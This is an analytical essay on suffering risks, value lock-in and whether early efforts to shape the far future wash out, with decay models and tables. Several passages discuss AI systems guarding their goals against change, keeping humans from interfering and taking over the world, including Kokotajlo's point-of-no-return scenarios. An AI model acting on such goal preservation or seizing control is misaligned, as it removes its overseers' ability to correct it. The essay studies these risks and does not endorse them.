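# When values become locked in, and whether early efforts to reduce future suffering last

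## Suffering risks and the objection that early efforts fade

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of events that would cause suffering on a cosmic scale, far exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. People who study s-risks usually start from longtermism, the view that anyone who wants to do good should give great weight to the far future, because most of the beings whom present actions can affect may live then. One objection to their work is that its effects will fade as later generations change course. One reply appeals to value lock-in, an event after which the values of all the actors powerful enough to shape the future stay within a much narrower range than before. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause lock-in within decades, in which case early influence would only have to last until then. The strength of this reply depends partly on when lock-in happens.

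### What counts as a suffering risk

Althaus and Gloor (2016) gave an early definition of s-risks as risks of suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". Baumann (2017), in *S-risk FAQ*, explains that "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering, and Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, add that the suffering must be severe. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, does not count factory farming as an s-risk, even though meat producers killed about 70 billion land animals in 2020, because an s-risk has to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude. Suffering on that scale would probably require settling space or creating very large numbers of digital minds, which could suffer according to some theories of consciousness but not others.

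Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. An incidental s-risk arises when an agent pursues a goal in a way that causes a great deal of suffering, without wanting the suffering itself. For example, an advanced AI system might predict how people will behave by running vast numbers of simulated minds that might be able to suffer. An agential s-risk arises when an agent wants to cause harm, as a sadistic ruler with a secure hold on advanced technology might. A natural s-risk arises without a powerful agent. Wild animals on many planets might live with hunger, disease and predation, as they do on Earth, though Baumann would call the risk incidental if humans had carried the animals there. Baumann worries least about natural s-risks because nobody has observed life elsewhere. He offers all these scenarios as informed guesses that may cover only a small fraction of the real risks.

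People who try to reduce s-risks mostly do research. They look for technologies, institutions and values that increase these risks, then try to get AI developers or policymakers to act on what they find. For example, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), its researchers studied how training a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it act maliciously in general, and whether training AI systems on zero-sum games makes them spiteful. They also drafted proposals for AI companies on how future AI systems should bargain, so that conflicts between them do less damage. The center was seeking $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* lists broader approaches, such as promoting both moral norms against risking large-scale suffering and stable political institutions that favour compromise.

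### Why acting early might matter more

The size of the future does not by itself show that present people can do much about it. A larger world contains more beings to help, but it also contains more agents trying to shape it, so each agent's share of the influence shrinks. The essay *Thoughts on longtermism* compares this to the choice between state and federal politics, where federal policy affects more people but each campaigner has less influence over it. If the two effects cancel, the number of future beings gives no reason by itself to work on the far future, and the case for doing so would require present people to have more power per head than later people will.

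Early leverage is the claim that people acting before lock-in can affect future suffering far more than people acting later. Part of the case is that earlier people can influence later ones, but not the reverse, and if civilisation spreads through space, almost everyone will live after the present generation. *Thoughts on longtermism* describes the present generation as a population bottleneck for this reason, but leaves open whether people in the 21st century have more influence than people in the 20th or the 22nd.

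The rest of the case concerns AI. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), AI smarter than humans would plausibly also be better than humans at preserving its goals, which makes it attractive to shape those goals beforehand. DiGiovanni explains that an agent judges its plans by its current goals, and by that standard, letting itself or a successor acquire different goals will usually be a bad plan. An AI that could outcompete other AIs and keep humans from interfering might therefore hold the world to its original goals for a very long time. In that case, the people who influenced those goals during development would also have influenced what happened afterward.

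If nothing fixes the goals, early efforts have much less leverage. *Thoughts on longtermism* concedes that present people's impact stays limited as long as the values and power structure of later generations drift, and the objection that early efforts fade starts from this concession.

### The washing-out objection

An effort washes out when its expected effect on the world fades as time passes and other causes take over. Applied to s-risks, the objection has three premises and a conclusion:

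1. Present efforts to reduce s-risks change something, such as a moral norm, a law or the design of an AI system.
2. While the future stays open, meaning that many different long-run outcomes remain likely, the expected effect of that change decays.
3. The future stays open long after present actors stop acting.
4. Therefore little of the effect reaches the period in which most of the suffering would occur.

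Almost every action has some permanent effects, because even a trivial one can alter who meets whom and so which people are born. But if nobody can foresee whether those effects will be good or bad, they give no reason to choose one action over another. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill therefore state the objection in terms of expected value in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021). The washing-out hypothesis, as they call it, is that the expected difference in value between the available actions shrinks with time, fast enough for near-term effects to matter most. They accept that this is true of some decisions.

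Historical evidence supports the second premise. The philosopher David Thorstad draws on persistence studies, a field that looks for lasting effects of past events. Researchers compared the most and least heavily bombed areas of Japan and Vietnam half a century later and found no statistically significant differences in population size, poverty rates or consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Other studies do appear to find lasting effects, tracing present-day gender roles to the introduction of the plough and low social trust in parts of Africa to the slave trade. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad replies that such findings are few and disputed, and that most of the events behind them also had short-term effects of comparable importance. Still, these apparent exceptions concern norms and trust more than bomb damage, and norms are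 closer to what people who reduce s-risks try to change.

From this evidence Thorstad infers what he calls rapid diminution: for most actions, the probability of a long-term impact falls so quickly as the impact gets larger that very large impacts add almost nothing to the expected value. Suppose the possible impacts of an action follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation worth ten lives. The chance of an impact worth more than fifty lives is then below one in a million, and the chance of an astronomical one is negligible. (Thorstad uses "washing out" for something else, the cancelling of possible good effects by possible bad ones. That is a doubt about whether anyone can tell which efforts help, and an effort could last for ever and still be open to it.)

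### The reply from persistent states

Greaves and MacAskill answer by describing a situation in which effects would not fade. They treat each way the world could be at a single moment as a point in a space, and history as a path through that space. A persistent state is a region of the space that the world, once inside, can be expected to stay in for an extremely long time. In the situation they describe, there are at least two such regions, and one is much better than the other. The world is in neither yet but might settle into one of them in the foreseeable future, and people can act now to change the probability that it settles into the better one.

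Suppose that an effort lowers the chance of ending up in the worse state from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent, and that the world will enter the better state if it avoids the worse one. The effort's expected benefit is then one thousandth of the difference in value between the two states, for every year they last. This benefit remains even if the effort is forgotten entirely, as long as it changed the odds before the world settled into one of the states.

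DiGiovanni applies the argument to s-risks. Some persistent states may be much more prone to astronomical suffering than others, and someone trying to avoid the worse ones has to predict only the relatively near-term events that affect which state the world enters. DiGiovanni admits that it may still be very hard to identify the dangerous states or to prevent a gradual slide into them.

This describes a possible situation, and whether the real world resembles it is an empirical question. Greaves and MacAskill offer two kinds of example, human extinction and rule by a superintelligence, meaning an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually every domain. The superintelligence could have seized power for itself or inherited it from a dictator who had given it his own goals.

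### Why extinction is a special case

People who doubt that anything else lasts tend to make an exception for extinction. Greaves and MacAskill call the non-existence of humanity "a persistent state par excellence", since the chance that humans would evolve again is minuscule. If 10<sup>14</sup> people are still to be born, which is the most cautious of their three estimates, then lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a million lives in expectation. Thorstad, who is sceptical about most claims of long-term influence, grants that asteroid detection may escape his objections. We can value asteroid detection knowing little about what later generations will do, as long as we know whether it is good that they exist.

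The exception is less secure than it looks, because the effect of preventing extinction may not last. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, observes that if humans died out a few decades later anyway, that would cancel the effect of having saved them this decade. Something else might also take humanity's place. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), thinks it more than 50 per cent likely that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals did not. Failing that, he puts the chance that aliens would settle this part of the cosmos at around 50 per cent. Together these guesses leave at most about a one-in-four chance that the region stays empty. If the replacements would be as good as a human civilisation, preventing extinction is worth perhaps a quarter of what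 it seemed to be.

People who want to reduce s-risks face a more basic difficulty. Work against extinction affects whether a civilisation survives, but does not directly affect how much suffering a surviving civilisation contains. Incidental and agential s-risks arise in futures where powerful agents survive and control enormous resources. Improving those futures requires making a lasting difference to what a surviving civilisation is like, which the objection rules out. Greaves and MacAskill's case for preventing extinction also assumes that people's lives are, on average, clearly good. Someone who prioritises preventing suffering may not accept this, and even if it is true, preventing extinction does not reduce the number of bad lives.

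The objection also applies to other longtermist work. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) defines persistence skepticism as the view that the effects of everything except the extinction of human-originating civilisation fade. Anyone who held this view consistently would have to give up work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. An AI that killed or disempowered humanity would probably go on to build its own civilisation, so human-originating civilisation would survive in the relevant sense. Preferring human control to AI control therefore assumes that one can foresee a lasting difference between the two civilisations. In a May 2026 reply to Hutchinson, MacAskill put the chance that an event by 2100 stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars at under 1 per cent. He put the chance that an event by 2100 meaningfully affects the long-term value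 of Earth-originating civilisation at over 50 per cent, and somewhat lower if the effect must also be predictable. These are one person's judgements, and Hutchinson remained unsure, citing a strong intuition that the effects of actions fade over centuries and millennia.

### The premise that a date could settle

The persistent-state reply does not refute the objection's second premise. The effects of early efforts may well fade while the future is open, and the historical record suggests that they usually do. But that record provides little evidence about how long the future will remain open. Forethought compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but still settles in a single slot. The comparison shows that past upheaval is compatible with a settled future, though it gives no reason to expect one soon.

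The disagreement therefore depends on the third premise, that the future stays open long after present actors stop acting. Given some agreement on what counts as lock-in, a date for it would confirm or refute this premise. If lock-in comes within the working lives of people now trying to reduce s-risks, the premise is false, and their efforts have only a few decades in which to fade. The premise is true if lock-in comes after thousands of years or never, in which case there is enough time for their efforts to fade. Testing it means weighing the reasons to expect lock-in soon after AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human against the reasons to expect it much later or not at all.

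## What counts as lock-in and which moment to date

Researchers use "lock-in" in several senses, and the same events can have different lock-in dates depending on the definition. Social scientists usually mean a strong form of path dependence. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, defines path dependence as the disproportionate influence of past decisions on later ones, for example by making one option more expensive than another. Lock-in is the stricter case in which a past choice makes the alternatives unattainable.

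Some machine-learning researchers use "lock-in" more narrowly. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) defines it as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, and models a group of people and AI systems that learn from one another. The group's belief moved towards the truth when mutual trust was just below a critical threshold, but the group settled on a false belief in all 15 simulations when trust was just above it. People who study the long-term future need a broader notion, because a group can be stuck with one false belief while most of the future remains undecided.

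### Four definitions

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by what they lock in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a dystopia in which civilisation survives with little or no value. Ord describes lock-in as making key aspects of a civilisation's future "almost impossible to change". This fits a regime that nobody has the power to remove, but it fits less well when somebody could change things and never will.

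In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman reject Ord's definition because applying it means deciding whose ability to make changes counts. That is hard when the powerful include AI systems that developers designed to dislike certain changes. Finnveden told the newsletter Future Matters that in such cases it makes little sense to distinguish between being unwilling to change something and being unable to.

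Their own definition is based on uncertainty instead. A feature of the long-run future is locked in at a given time if its outcome is notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterward. These are the probabilities an imaginary observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations, without being able to foresee chance events such as the weather. People can therefore be wrong about whether lock-in has happened. Value lock-in, where the feature is the values of all powerful actors, need not be permanent, but it must last for millions of years and substantially affect how good the future is. For example, it might end after a billion years when the civilisation meets aliens.

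MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, calls this the best definition he knows, but he points out that it draws no sharp line, since nothing determines how much uncertainty is "notable". He prefers to look for effects that meet three conditions:

1. The effect could easily not have occurred.
2. It will, in expectation, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime.
3. It changes how good one should expect the future to be, even the very distant future.

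MacAskill calls this persistent path-dependence. The first condition excludes anything that would have happened anyway, but the definition still covers more than the others do. Suppose someone builds a superintelligence that does what its developers intend, and either the United States or China then dominates the world. The winner's system of government might later change dramatically, so no particular regime would be permanent, but the expected value of the future might still depend on which country won. MacAskill now uses "lock-in" only as shorthand for a large amount of path-dependence, partly because he thinks the word leads people to underestimate how much they can achieve.

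Baumann, in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *How can we influence the long-term future?*, treats history as a changing balance of power between value systems, which may eventually reach a steady state. He distinguishes three forms:

- In a singleton, one actor holds all power, though its values may be a compromise between many views.
- In a multipolar outcome, several stable centres of power have different values. If they cooperate fully, the result is equivalent to a singleton with compromise values. If they do not, they may come into conflict.
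- In extinction, no actor is left to shape the universe.

These forms help in thinking about s-risks because they show who would be able to cause suffering and whether conflict could continue. The definition leaves out lasting effects on a world that never reaches a stable state. Baumann accepts that such effects are possible but thinks they would be very hard to produce predictably.

### Hard cases

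The definitions give the same result for extinction but different results for the cases below. The entries for MacAskill assume that the outcome was avoidable and affects how good the future is.

| Case | Ord | Finnveden and colleagues | MacAskill | Baumann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dictator could change course but will not | Depends on whose ability counts | Lock-in | Path-dependence | Singleton |
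| A constitution permits amendment, but only by vote | Lock-in of the procedure only | Lock-in of the procedure only, unless the votes are predictable | Path-dependence | No steady state while voters' values keep shifting |
| A society cycles for ever between two conditions | Lock-in if nobody can break the cycle | Lock-in | Path-dependence | No steady state |
| Groups with different values divide the star systems | Lock-in if nobody can change the division | Lock-in of the division, but not necessarily of values | Path-dependence | Multipolar outcome if the groups are stable |
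| A society has reflected at length and is unlikely to change its mind | No lock-in if it still could | Lock-in | Path-dependence only if it could easily have reached other conclusions | Steady state |

For MacAskill, rulers who could change society but will not are central examples of what "lock-in" should cover. If a dictator has not yet made up his mind, value lock-in has not happened, because he might still give up power or rethink his values, and many outcomes remain likely. MacAskill would still count the dictator's rise as persistent path-dependence, because dictators often want to entrench themselves and never have to hear an opposing argument.

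A constitution is an example of partial lock-in, in which some features are settled and others stay open. Finnveden and colleagues describe institutions that are stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. In such a society, some effects of early efforts would last longer than others. If the constitution protected digital minds in a clause that no vote could change, the protection would last, whereas a campaign that had only changed voters' opinions could lose its effect at any later election. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, describes a more extreme case, a society that deliberately prevents lock-in and enforces diversity, so that its openness would last but almost anything else could change.

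Cycles are a problem for any definition of lock-in that requires one condition to persist. If a society alternates for ever between boom and bust, neither phase lasts, yet the pattern is predictable. Baumann mentions perpetual loops but sets them aside as less plausible than a steady state. They matter for s-risks if one phase contains enormous suffering, because making that phase milder in every cycle would have a lasting effect, unlike only delaying it. MacAskill warns against the opposite mistake of describing societies so loosely that almost anything persists. A free and happy society might last for thousands of years while its culture kept changing, and few people would call it locked in.

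Dividing space among groups could settle who controls what without settling how each group behaves. In an example from Finnveden and colleagues, independent groups send out waves of colonists in different directions, and global coordination is never feasible again. This is lock-in, but it is value lock-in only if the groups' values also stop changing. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds that the value of such a future depends on how much each group controls. A small early change in the groups' relative power could then change the amount of suffering proportionally, without determining the whole civilisation's future.

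Finnveden and his co-authors admit that their definition does not distinguish a society that has finished reflecting from one that rashly fixed its first guess about how to live. Finnveden told Future Matters that the definition is therefore unsuitable for separating good futures from bad ones. The definition can still help answer the washing-out objection, since an effect can last whether it is good or bad.

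The objection does require MacAskill's first condition. If every society that reflected for long enough reached the same conclusions, an early effort to change values would make no difference to the final result, even though lock-in had occurred. Competition could have a similar effect. Karnofsky describes a future in which military rivalry fills most of the galaxy with the most productive and aggressive beings, whatever anyone would have preferred. People could then make a lasting difference by preventing that kind of competition, but probably not by changing the competitors' values.

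### Four dates

A forecast of human-level AI is not a forecast of lock-in. Anyone who wants to date lock-in has to keep four moments apart:

1. Human-level AI exists, meaning AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a human.
2. Stable institutions become feasible, so that a group with enough power and resources could preserve its chosen values for millions of years.
3. The point of no return passes, after which lock-in to a particular range of outcomes will very probably follow.
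4. Lock-in is complete, because the arrangements that will last are in place.

These moments need not come in this order. Finnveden and colleagues accept that stable institutions might not be feasible as soon as human-level AI exists, because developers might need more time to make AI with the right stabilising properties. They also think it plausible that AI well below human level in some areas would be enough, in which case stable institutions would become feasible before human-level AI exists. They argue mainly about feasibility and leave open whether anyone would choose to build such institutions.

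Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, makes a similar distinction about the risk that AI systems seize control of the world. He argues that the date that matters for planning is when people trying to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so, which may come years before AI systems hold any political power. In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to make it safe and rival developers are about to release their own. In another, weaker AI systems have become so profitable that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow their development. In a third, AI is not very capable except at persuasion, but persuasion tools have made public debate so partisan that governments and AI developers cannot be convinced to take the risk seriously.

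Kokotajlo calls this day the point of no return. It differs slightly from the third date above because it depends on who is trying to exert influence. A group of campaigners might lose all its influence in 2030 while governments went on arguing about the future for another century. The future would still be open during that time, and whatever the campaigners had achieved could fade.

The fourth date may not be a single moment. Finnveden and colleagues describe gradual lock-in, in which a dominant group first makes itself stable for a few decades and later for a few hundred years. This is easier than doing everything at once, because the group can spread the effort over time and improve its technology as it goes. It can also put off deciding what to preserve. A society might begin by protecting itself from collapse, then reflect for hundreds of years and become less and less likely to abandon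 its values, with no particular day on which they became locked in.

### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill's idea of lock-in escape velocity explains how the point of no return could come before stable institutions are feasible. Suppose that the leaders of a new world government are very likely to stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to make it very likely that they will last another 20, and use the 20 to secure another 40. If the doubling continues, ten periods cover 10,230 years. The leaders never need a plan that works for ever, because they only have to use each period to secure the next.

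Escape velocity requires the leaders' risk of losing power to shrink quickly enough from one period to the next that the total risk stays small. Longer periods are not enough by themselves. If the leaders have a 5 per cent chance of losing power in every period, they have a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten periods and a 36 per cent chance of surviving twenty, and they will almost certainly fall in the end. But if the risk starts at 5 per cent and halves with each new period, they have about a 90 per cent chance of never falling. AI could make escape velocity possible by removing many of the usual causes of a regime's fall, such as the death of its leaders.

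*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a dictator who secures 10 years in power, then 20 more, and reaches human-level AI within those 20. Suppose the dictator takes power in year 0, human-level AI arrives in year 25, permanently stable institutions become feasible in year 28, and the regime finishes building them in year 40. If a well-informed observer in year 0 would have given the regime a 90 per cent chance of finishing them, the point of no return came in year 0, 28 years before such institutions were feasible.

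The definitions give different dates for the same events. Finnveden and his co-authors put lock-in in year 0, because the range of likely outcomes shrinks then. *Beyond Existential Risk* also puts it in year 0, because its definition includes entering the "basin of attraction" of a lasting state, the conditions from which a civilisation will tend to end up in that state. Baumann's steady state arrives only around year 40, when the balance of power has stopped changing.

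The date of the point of no return depends on how likely other outcomes were at the time. If the dictator survived only because human-level AI arrived before his 30 years ran out, and nobody could have expected this, then the point of no return came later than year 0. MacAskill suggests that even the founders of the United States may have had a permanent effect. The liberal values in their constitution have lasted for over 250 years, and the country might build AI-enforced institutions on them if it wins the race to superintelligence. That would be persistent path-dependence, but the 18th century would not have been a point of no return, because too many other outcomes were likely then.

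Entrenchment can also deepen over time. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill notes that a group might at first secure only its hold on power and begin to lock in laws or values later. Who rules could then be settled long before what the rulers will do.

People can use the same process to postpone value lock-in by repeatedly extending a period of reflection. MacAskill imagines that the leading country pauses the development of its most advanced AI for a month, finds it needs more time to think, and extends the pause again and again. A global convention could likewise write a constitution that lasts only a year before the parties renegotiate it.

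### The date that matters for the objection

The washing-out objection depends on how long the future stays open, which is until the point of no return. After that point, the outcome will very probably fall within a narrow range whatever else happens. The effect of an early effort therefore has to last until the point of no return, but not until lock-in is complete. The date of human-level AI matters only as evidence about when the point of no return will come.

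For s-risks, the relevant point of no return is when whatever determines the amount of future suffering becomes fixed. This might be who holds power, how they treat digital minds, or how they handle conflicts, and these may be settled at different times. For example, if one country became permanently dominant but had not yet decided how to treat digital minds, the effects of earlier campaigns to protect them could still wash out.

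Two people can therefore agree about when human-level AI will arrive and still disagree by centuries about when lock-in happens. Suppose both expect human-level AI in 2030. One thinks that by 2028 a single government will have a lead that it can turn into permanent control, and that its leaders' values will not change much afterward. The other expects several powers to remain, none of which wants to fix its values until people have reflected for centuries, and puts the point of no return in 2400. They disagree about politics and human motives, and perhaps also about whether a settled distribution of power counts as lock-in while values are still changing. If someone changes a moral norm in 2027, the effect has to last one year to reach lock-in on the first view and 373 years on the second.

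## How the survival of early influence depends on the date

Whether an early effort still matters when values lock in depends on how far off lock-in is and how quickly the effort's effects fade. The date makes a large difference only when the effects fade at an intermediate rate. Effects that disappear within a few years will be almost gone whether lock-in comes in 30 years or 1,000, while effects that last tens of thousands of years will mostly survive either way. A simple model shows roughly where the intermediate range lies. The half-lives and dates below are illustrative, since how long real efforts last has to be estimated from historical evidence.

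### A fixed date

Suppose that an effort's expected effect on values or institutions shrinks by the same fraction every year. Its half-life, h, is the time it takes to lose half of that effect. If lock-in comes after T years, the share of the effect still present by then is the carry-through, C:

C = 2<sup>−T/h</sup>

If a law that protects digital minds has a half-life of 100 years, the chance that it still makes a difference is a half after one century, a quarter after two, and about a thousandth after ten. Its expected effect shrinks at the same rate, although at any given time the law either still makes a difference or doesn't.

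| Half-life | Lock-in after 30 years | Lock-in after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.6% | Practically nil |
| 100 years | 81% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 years | 99.8% | 93% |

The washing-out objection largely succeeds in the top row even if lock-in is only 30 years away, and fails in the bottom row even if lock-in is a millennium away. Whether it succeeds depends on the date only in the middle row. Moving lock-in from year 1,000 to year 30 raises the surviving share of the original effect by more than 50 percentage points only if the half-life is between about 30 and 940 years, which is almost exactly the range between the two dates. The increase is greatest at a half-life of about 190 years, where carry-through is 90 per cent for the early date and 3 per cent for the late one.

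This measures the difference as a share of the original effect. Someone who thinks the stakes are astronomical might care about the top row too, because 1.6 per cent of an effect on cosmic suffering could still outweigh everything the effort achieves in the present. The share left after 1,000 years, by contrast, is smaller than one part in 10<sup>60</sup>. The date therefore matters for them even when effects fade fast, although the case then depends on the small part of the effect that survives.

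The formula also assumes steady decay. Some kinds of influence may not decay in expectation, and for those the date would not affect carry-through.

### Uncertainty about the date

Nobody knows when lock-in will happen, so the relevant figure is the average carry-through over all the possible dates. Suppose the half-life is 100 years, and there is a 30 per cent chance of lock-in after 30 years and a 70 per cent chance of lock-in after 1,000. Expected carry-through is then

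0.3 × 81% + 0.7 × 0.1% ≈ 24%

and the early case supplies more than 99 per cent of it.

Averaging the dates first would understate how much of the effect survives. The average date in this example is 709 years away, and an effort with a half-life of 100 years would keep only 0.7 per cent of its effect until then. The two methods give different results because the decay curve is steep at first and then nearly flat. Moving lock-in from year 709 to year 30 preserves about 80 percentage points more of the effect, while moving it to year 1,000 loses less than one point.

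People who work on s-risks therefore do not have to believe that early lock-in is likely. With a half-life of 100 years, even a 5 per cent chance of lock-in after 30 years gives a carry-through of about 4 per cent, roughly 40 times what it would be if the later date were certain. But their probability of early lock-in also limits the carry-through they can claim, so someone who puts it at 5 per cent should expect most efforts of this kind to have no lasting effect.

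### A constant chance of lock-in each year

Instead of two possible dates, suppose that lock-in could happen in any year, with the same small chance λ each year until it does. If the yearly rate of decay is δ, which equals 0.693 divided by the half-life, expected carry-through is

C = λ / (λ + δ)

An early effort's effect lasts if lock-in preserves it before something cancels it. If lock-in happens at rate λ and cancellation at rate δ, the chance that lock-in comes first is λ/(λ + δ).

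If lock-in has a 0.1 per cent chance each year, the average wait is 1,000 years. With a half-life of 100 years, δ is about 0.69 per cent, so carry-through is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.69), or about 13 per cent. With a fixed date 1,000 years away, carry-through was only 0.1 per cent.

| Half-life | Fixed date, 30 years | Average wait, 30 years | Fixed date, 1,000 years | Average wait, 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
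| 5 years | 1.6% | 19% | Practically nil | 0.7% |
| 100 years | 81% | 83% | 0.1% | 13% |
| 10,000 years | 99.8% | 99.8% | 93% | 94% |

The difference arises because lock-in may happen much sooner than average. In the example with a 1,000-year average wait, lock-in has a 26 per cent chance of happening within 300 years, and that possibility accounts for about 91 per cent of the carry-through. Some very long waits raise the average, but an effort that has already faded loses almost nothing more if lock-in takes 5,000 years instead of 2,000.

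This result depends on lock-in being possible from the start. Suppose instead that lock-in is impossible for 500 years, perhaps because the leading powers have agreed to prevent it, and then has a 0.2 per cent chance of happening each year. The average wait is still 1,000 years, but carry-through falls from 13 per cent to 0.7 per cent. An average or median date is therefore a poor guide to whether early efforts survive. For efforts with a half-life of about a century, survival depends mostly on the probability of lock-in within the next century or two.

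### Why eventual lock-in is not enough

Finnveden and colleagues, in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, give a reason to expect some kind of lock-in eventually. If the world has a fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, it will almost certainly enter one given enough time. A yearly chance of 0.1 per cent means a 63 per cent chance of entering one within 1,000 years and a 99.3 per cent chance within 5,000. With a yearly chance of one in a million, the same probabilities are reached after one million and five million years, which is a short time compared with how long a civilisation could last.

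The yearly chance of lock-in might not stay fixed. If it starts at 0.1 per cent and halves every century, the chance that lock-in ever happens is only about 13 per cent. Finnveden and his co-authors partly answer this by arguing that many stable states do not seem too unlikely at present, so if they all became very unlikely and stayed that way, this would suggest that some feature of the world had stabilised. That may be right, but if the stable feature is openness, as in Karnofsky's society that enforces diversity, the effects of earlier work on s-risks could still fade.

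Even if the argument succeeds, it says nothing about carry-through. It works for any yearly chance above zero, however small, whereas carry-through depends on how that chance compares with the rate of decay. The following cases all use a half-life of 100 years:

| Yearly chance of lock-in | Chance that lock-in ever happens | Carry-through |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, constant | Almost certain | 13% |
| One in a million, constant | Almost certain | 0.01% |
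| 0.1% at first, halving every century | 13% | 7% |

In the second case, lock-in will almost certainly happen, but too late to preserve early influence. In the third, it will probably never happen, but early efforts keep several hundred times as much of their expected effect as in the second, because most of the chance of lock-in falls in the first two centuries. Replying to the washing-out objection that the future must settle down sooner or later is therefore not enough, because the survival of early influence depends on when that happens.

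### How long the effect lasts afterward

A locked-in state can still end, so lock-in does not make an effect permanent. *Until the stars burn out*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates that a state with a yearly chance k of ending lasts 1/k − 1 years on average, so a chance of one in a million gives 999,999 years. The post puts k between one in 100,000 and one in a trillion, but this is a guess, with only about even odds that the range contains the true value.

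A catastrophe could end the state, and so could a change of plan by the AI in charge. In one of the post's examples, an AI creates suffering programs because they help it pursue its goals, and later replaces them with happy programs because those are more efficient. The suffering stops even though the AI's goals have not changed. This is a reason to expect incidental s-risks to end sooner than agential ones, in which somebody wants the suffering.

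If the locked-in state lasts longer, any influence that survives until lock-in is worth more. Its value rises by the same factor for early and late dates, so the ratios in the earlier tables don't change. But a longer-lasting state can change whether the remaining influence is worth more than the good the same money could do now.

*The expected value of the long-term future* (Sittler, 2018) models how reducing extinction risk affects civilisation's expected lifespan. If the risk is the same in every century, removing all of this century's risk adds only one century, whatever the level of risk. If the risk is high, civilisation will probably end soon anyway, and if it is low, there is little to remove. The result changes if the risk is 10 per cent per century for 1,000 years and some event then lowers it permanently to 0.1 per cent. Removing this century's risk now adds about 39 centuries,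 because a civilisation that reaches the event can expect to last for a very long time. If the event comes after 10,000 years instead, Sittler's formula again gives about one century, since civilisation would almost certainly have ended before then. Lock-in could similarly preserve early influence on values, but only if it came soon enough for that influence to survive until then.

### Tarsney's model of cancelling events

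*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, by Tarsney, models in more detail how stable the later period has to be. Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on existential risk would slightly raise the probability that an intelligent civilisation exists 1,000 years from now, when the far future begins in the model.

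After that date, "exogenous nullifying events" can cancel the difference the work made. A negative event, such as a war that destroys civilisation, removes what the work had saved. A positive event, such as another intelligent species evolving after humans die out, produces the same good outcome without the work. If these events occur at a combined rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e<sup>−rt</sup>, the same steady decay as before.

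The half-life of a norm or a law also depends on these two kinds of event. Suppose a campaign persuades a country to pass a law protecting digital minds. Each year there is a 0.4 per cent chance that a later government will abolish the protection, and a 0.3 per cent chance that someone else would have introduced it if the law had never passed. Together the rates come to 0.7 per cent a year, which gives a half-life of 99 years. Even if the law is never abolished, the campaign eventually loses its effect, because the country would sooner or later have had the law anyway.

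For the work on existential risk, the expected value is

EV = p × ∫ (v<sub>e</sub> + v<sub>s</sub> × n(t)) × e<sup>−rt</sup> dt

where p is the change in the probability that civilisation exists at the start of the far future, v<sub>e</sub> is the yearly value of civilisation on Earth, v<sub>s</sub> is the yearly value per settled star, and n(t) is the number of stars settled by time t. The integral runs until the last stars burn out, in about 10<sup>14</sup> years. Settlers spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, so the number of stars grows roughly with the cube of time.

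Tarsney picks cautious values. He assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for 1,000 years, it could raise its chance of surviving that long by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup>. He also assumes that each star supports 300 million people on average and that Earth keeps producing as much value as it does today. He does not estimate r, but calculates the result for a wide range of values. In the table, a value of 1 means as good as the public health programmes, and the half-lives follow from the rates.

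| Cancelling events per year (r) | Half-life | Value if humans settle space | Value if humans stay on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 690 years | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 years | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,000 years | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 690,000 years | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 million | 69 million years | 450 billion | 1.2 |

If humans settle space, the work on existential risk is better as long as r is below about 0.000135 per year, or one cancelling event every 7,400 years. If they stay on Earth, r has to be below about 0.000000012, or one event every 83 million years, which Tarsney considers very demanding. The Earth-bound threshold depends heavily on his cautious assumptions, however. If $1 million buys a one-in-ten-billion reduction in risk, and the solar system eventually holds 100 times as much value as today, the threshold rises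 to 0.006 per year, a half-life of only about 115 years.

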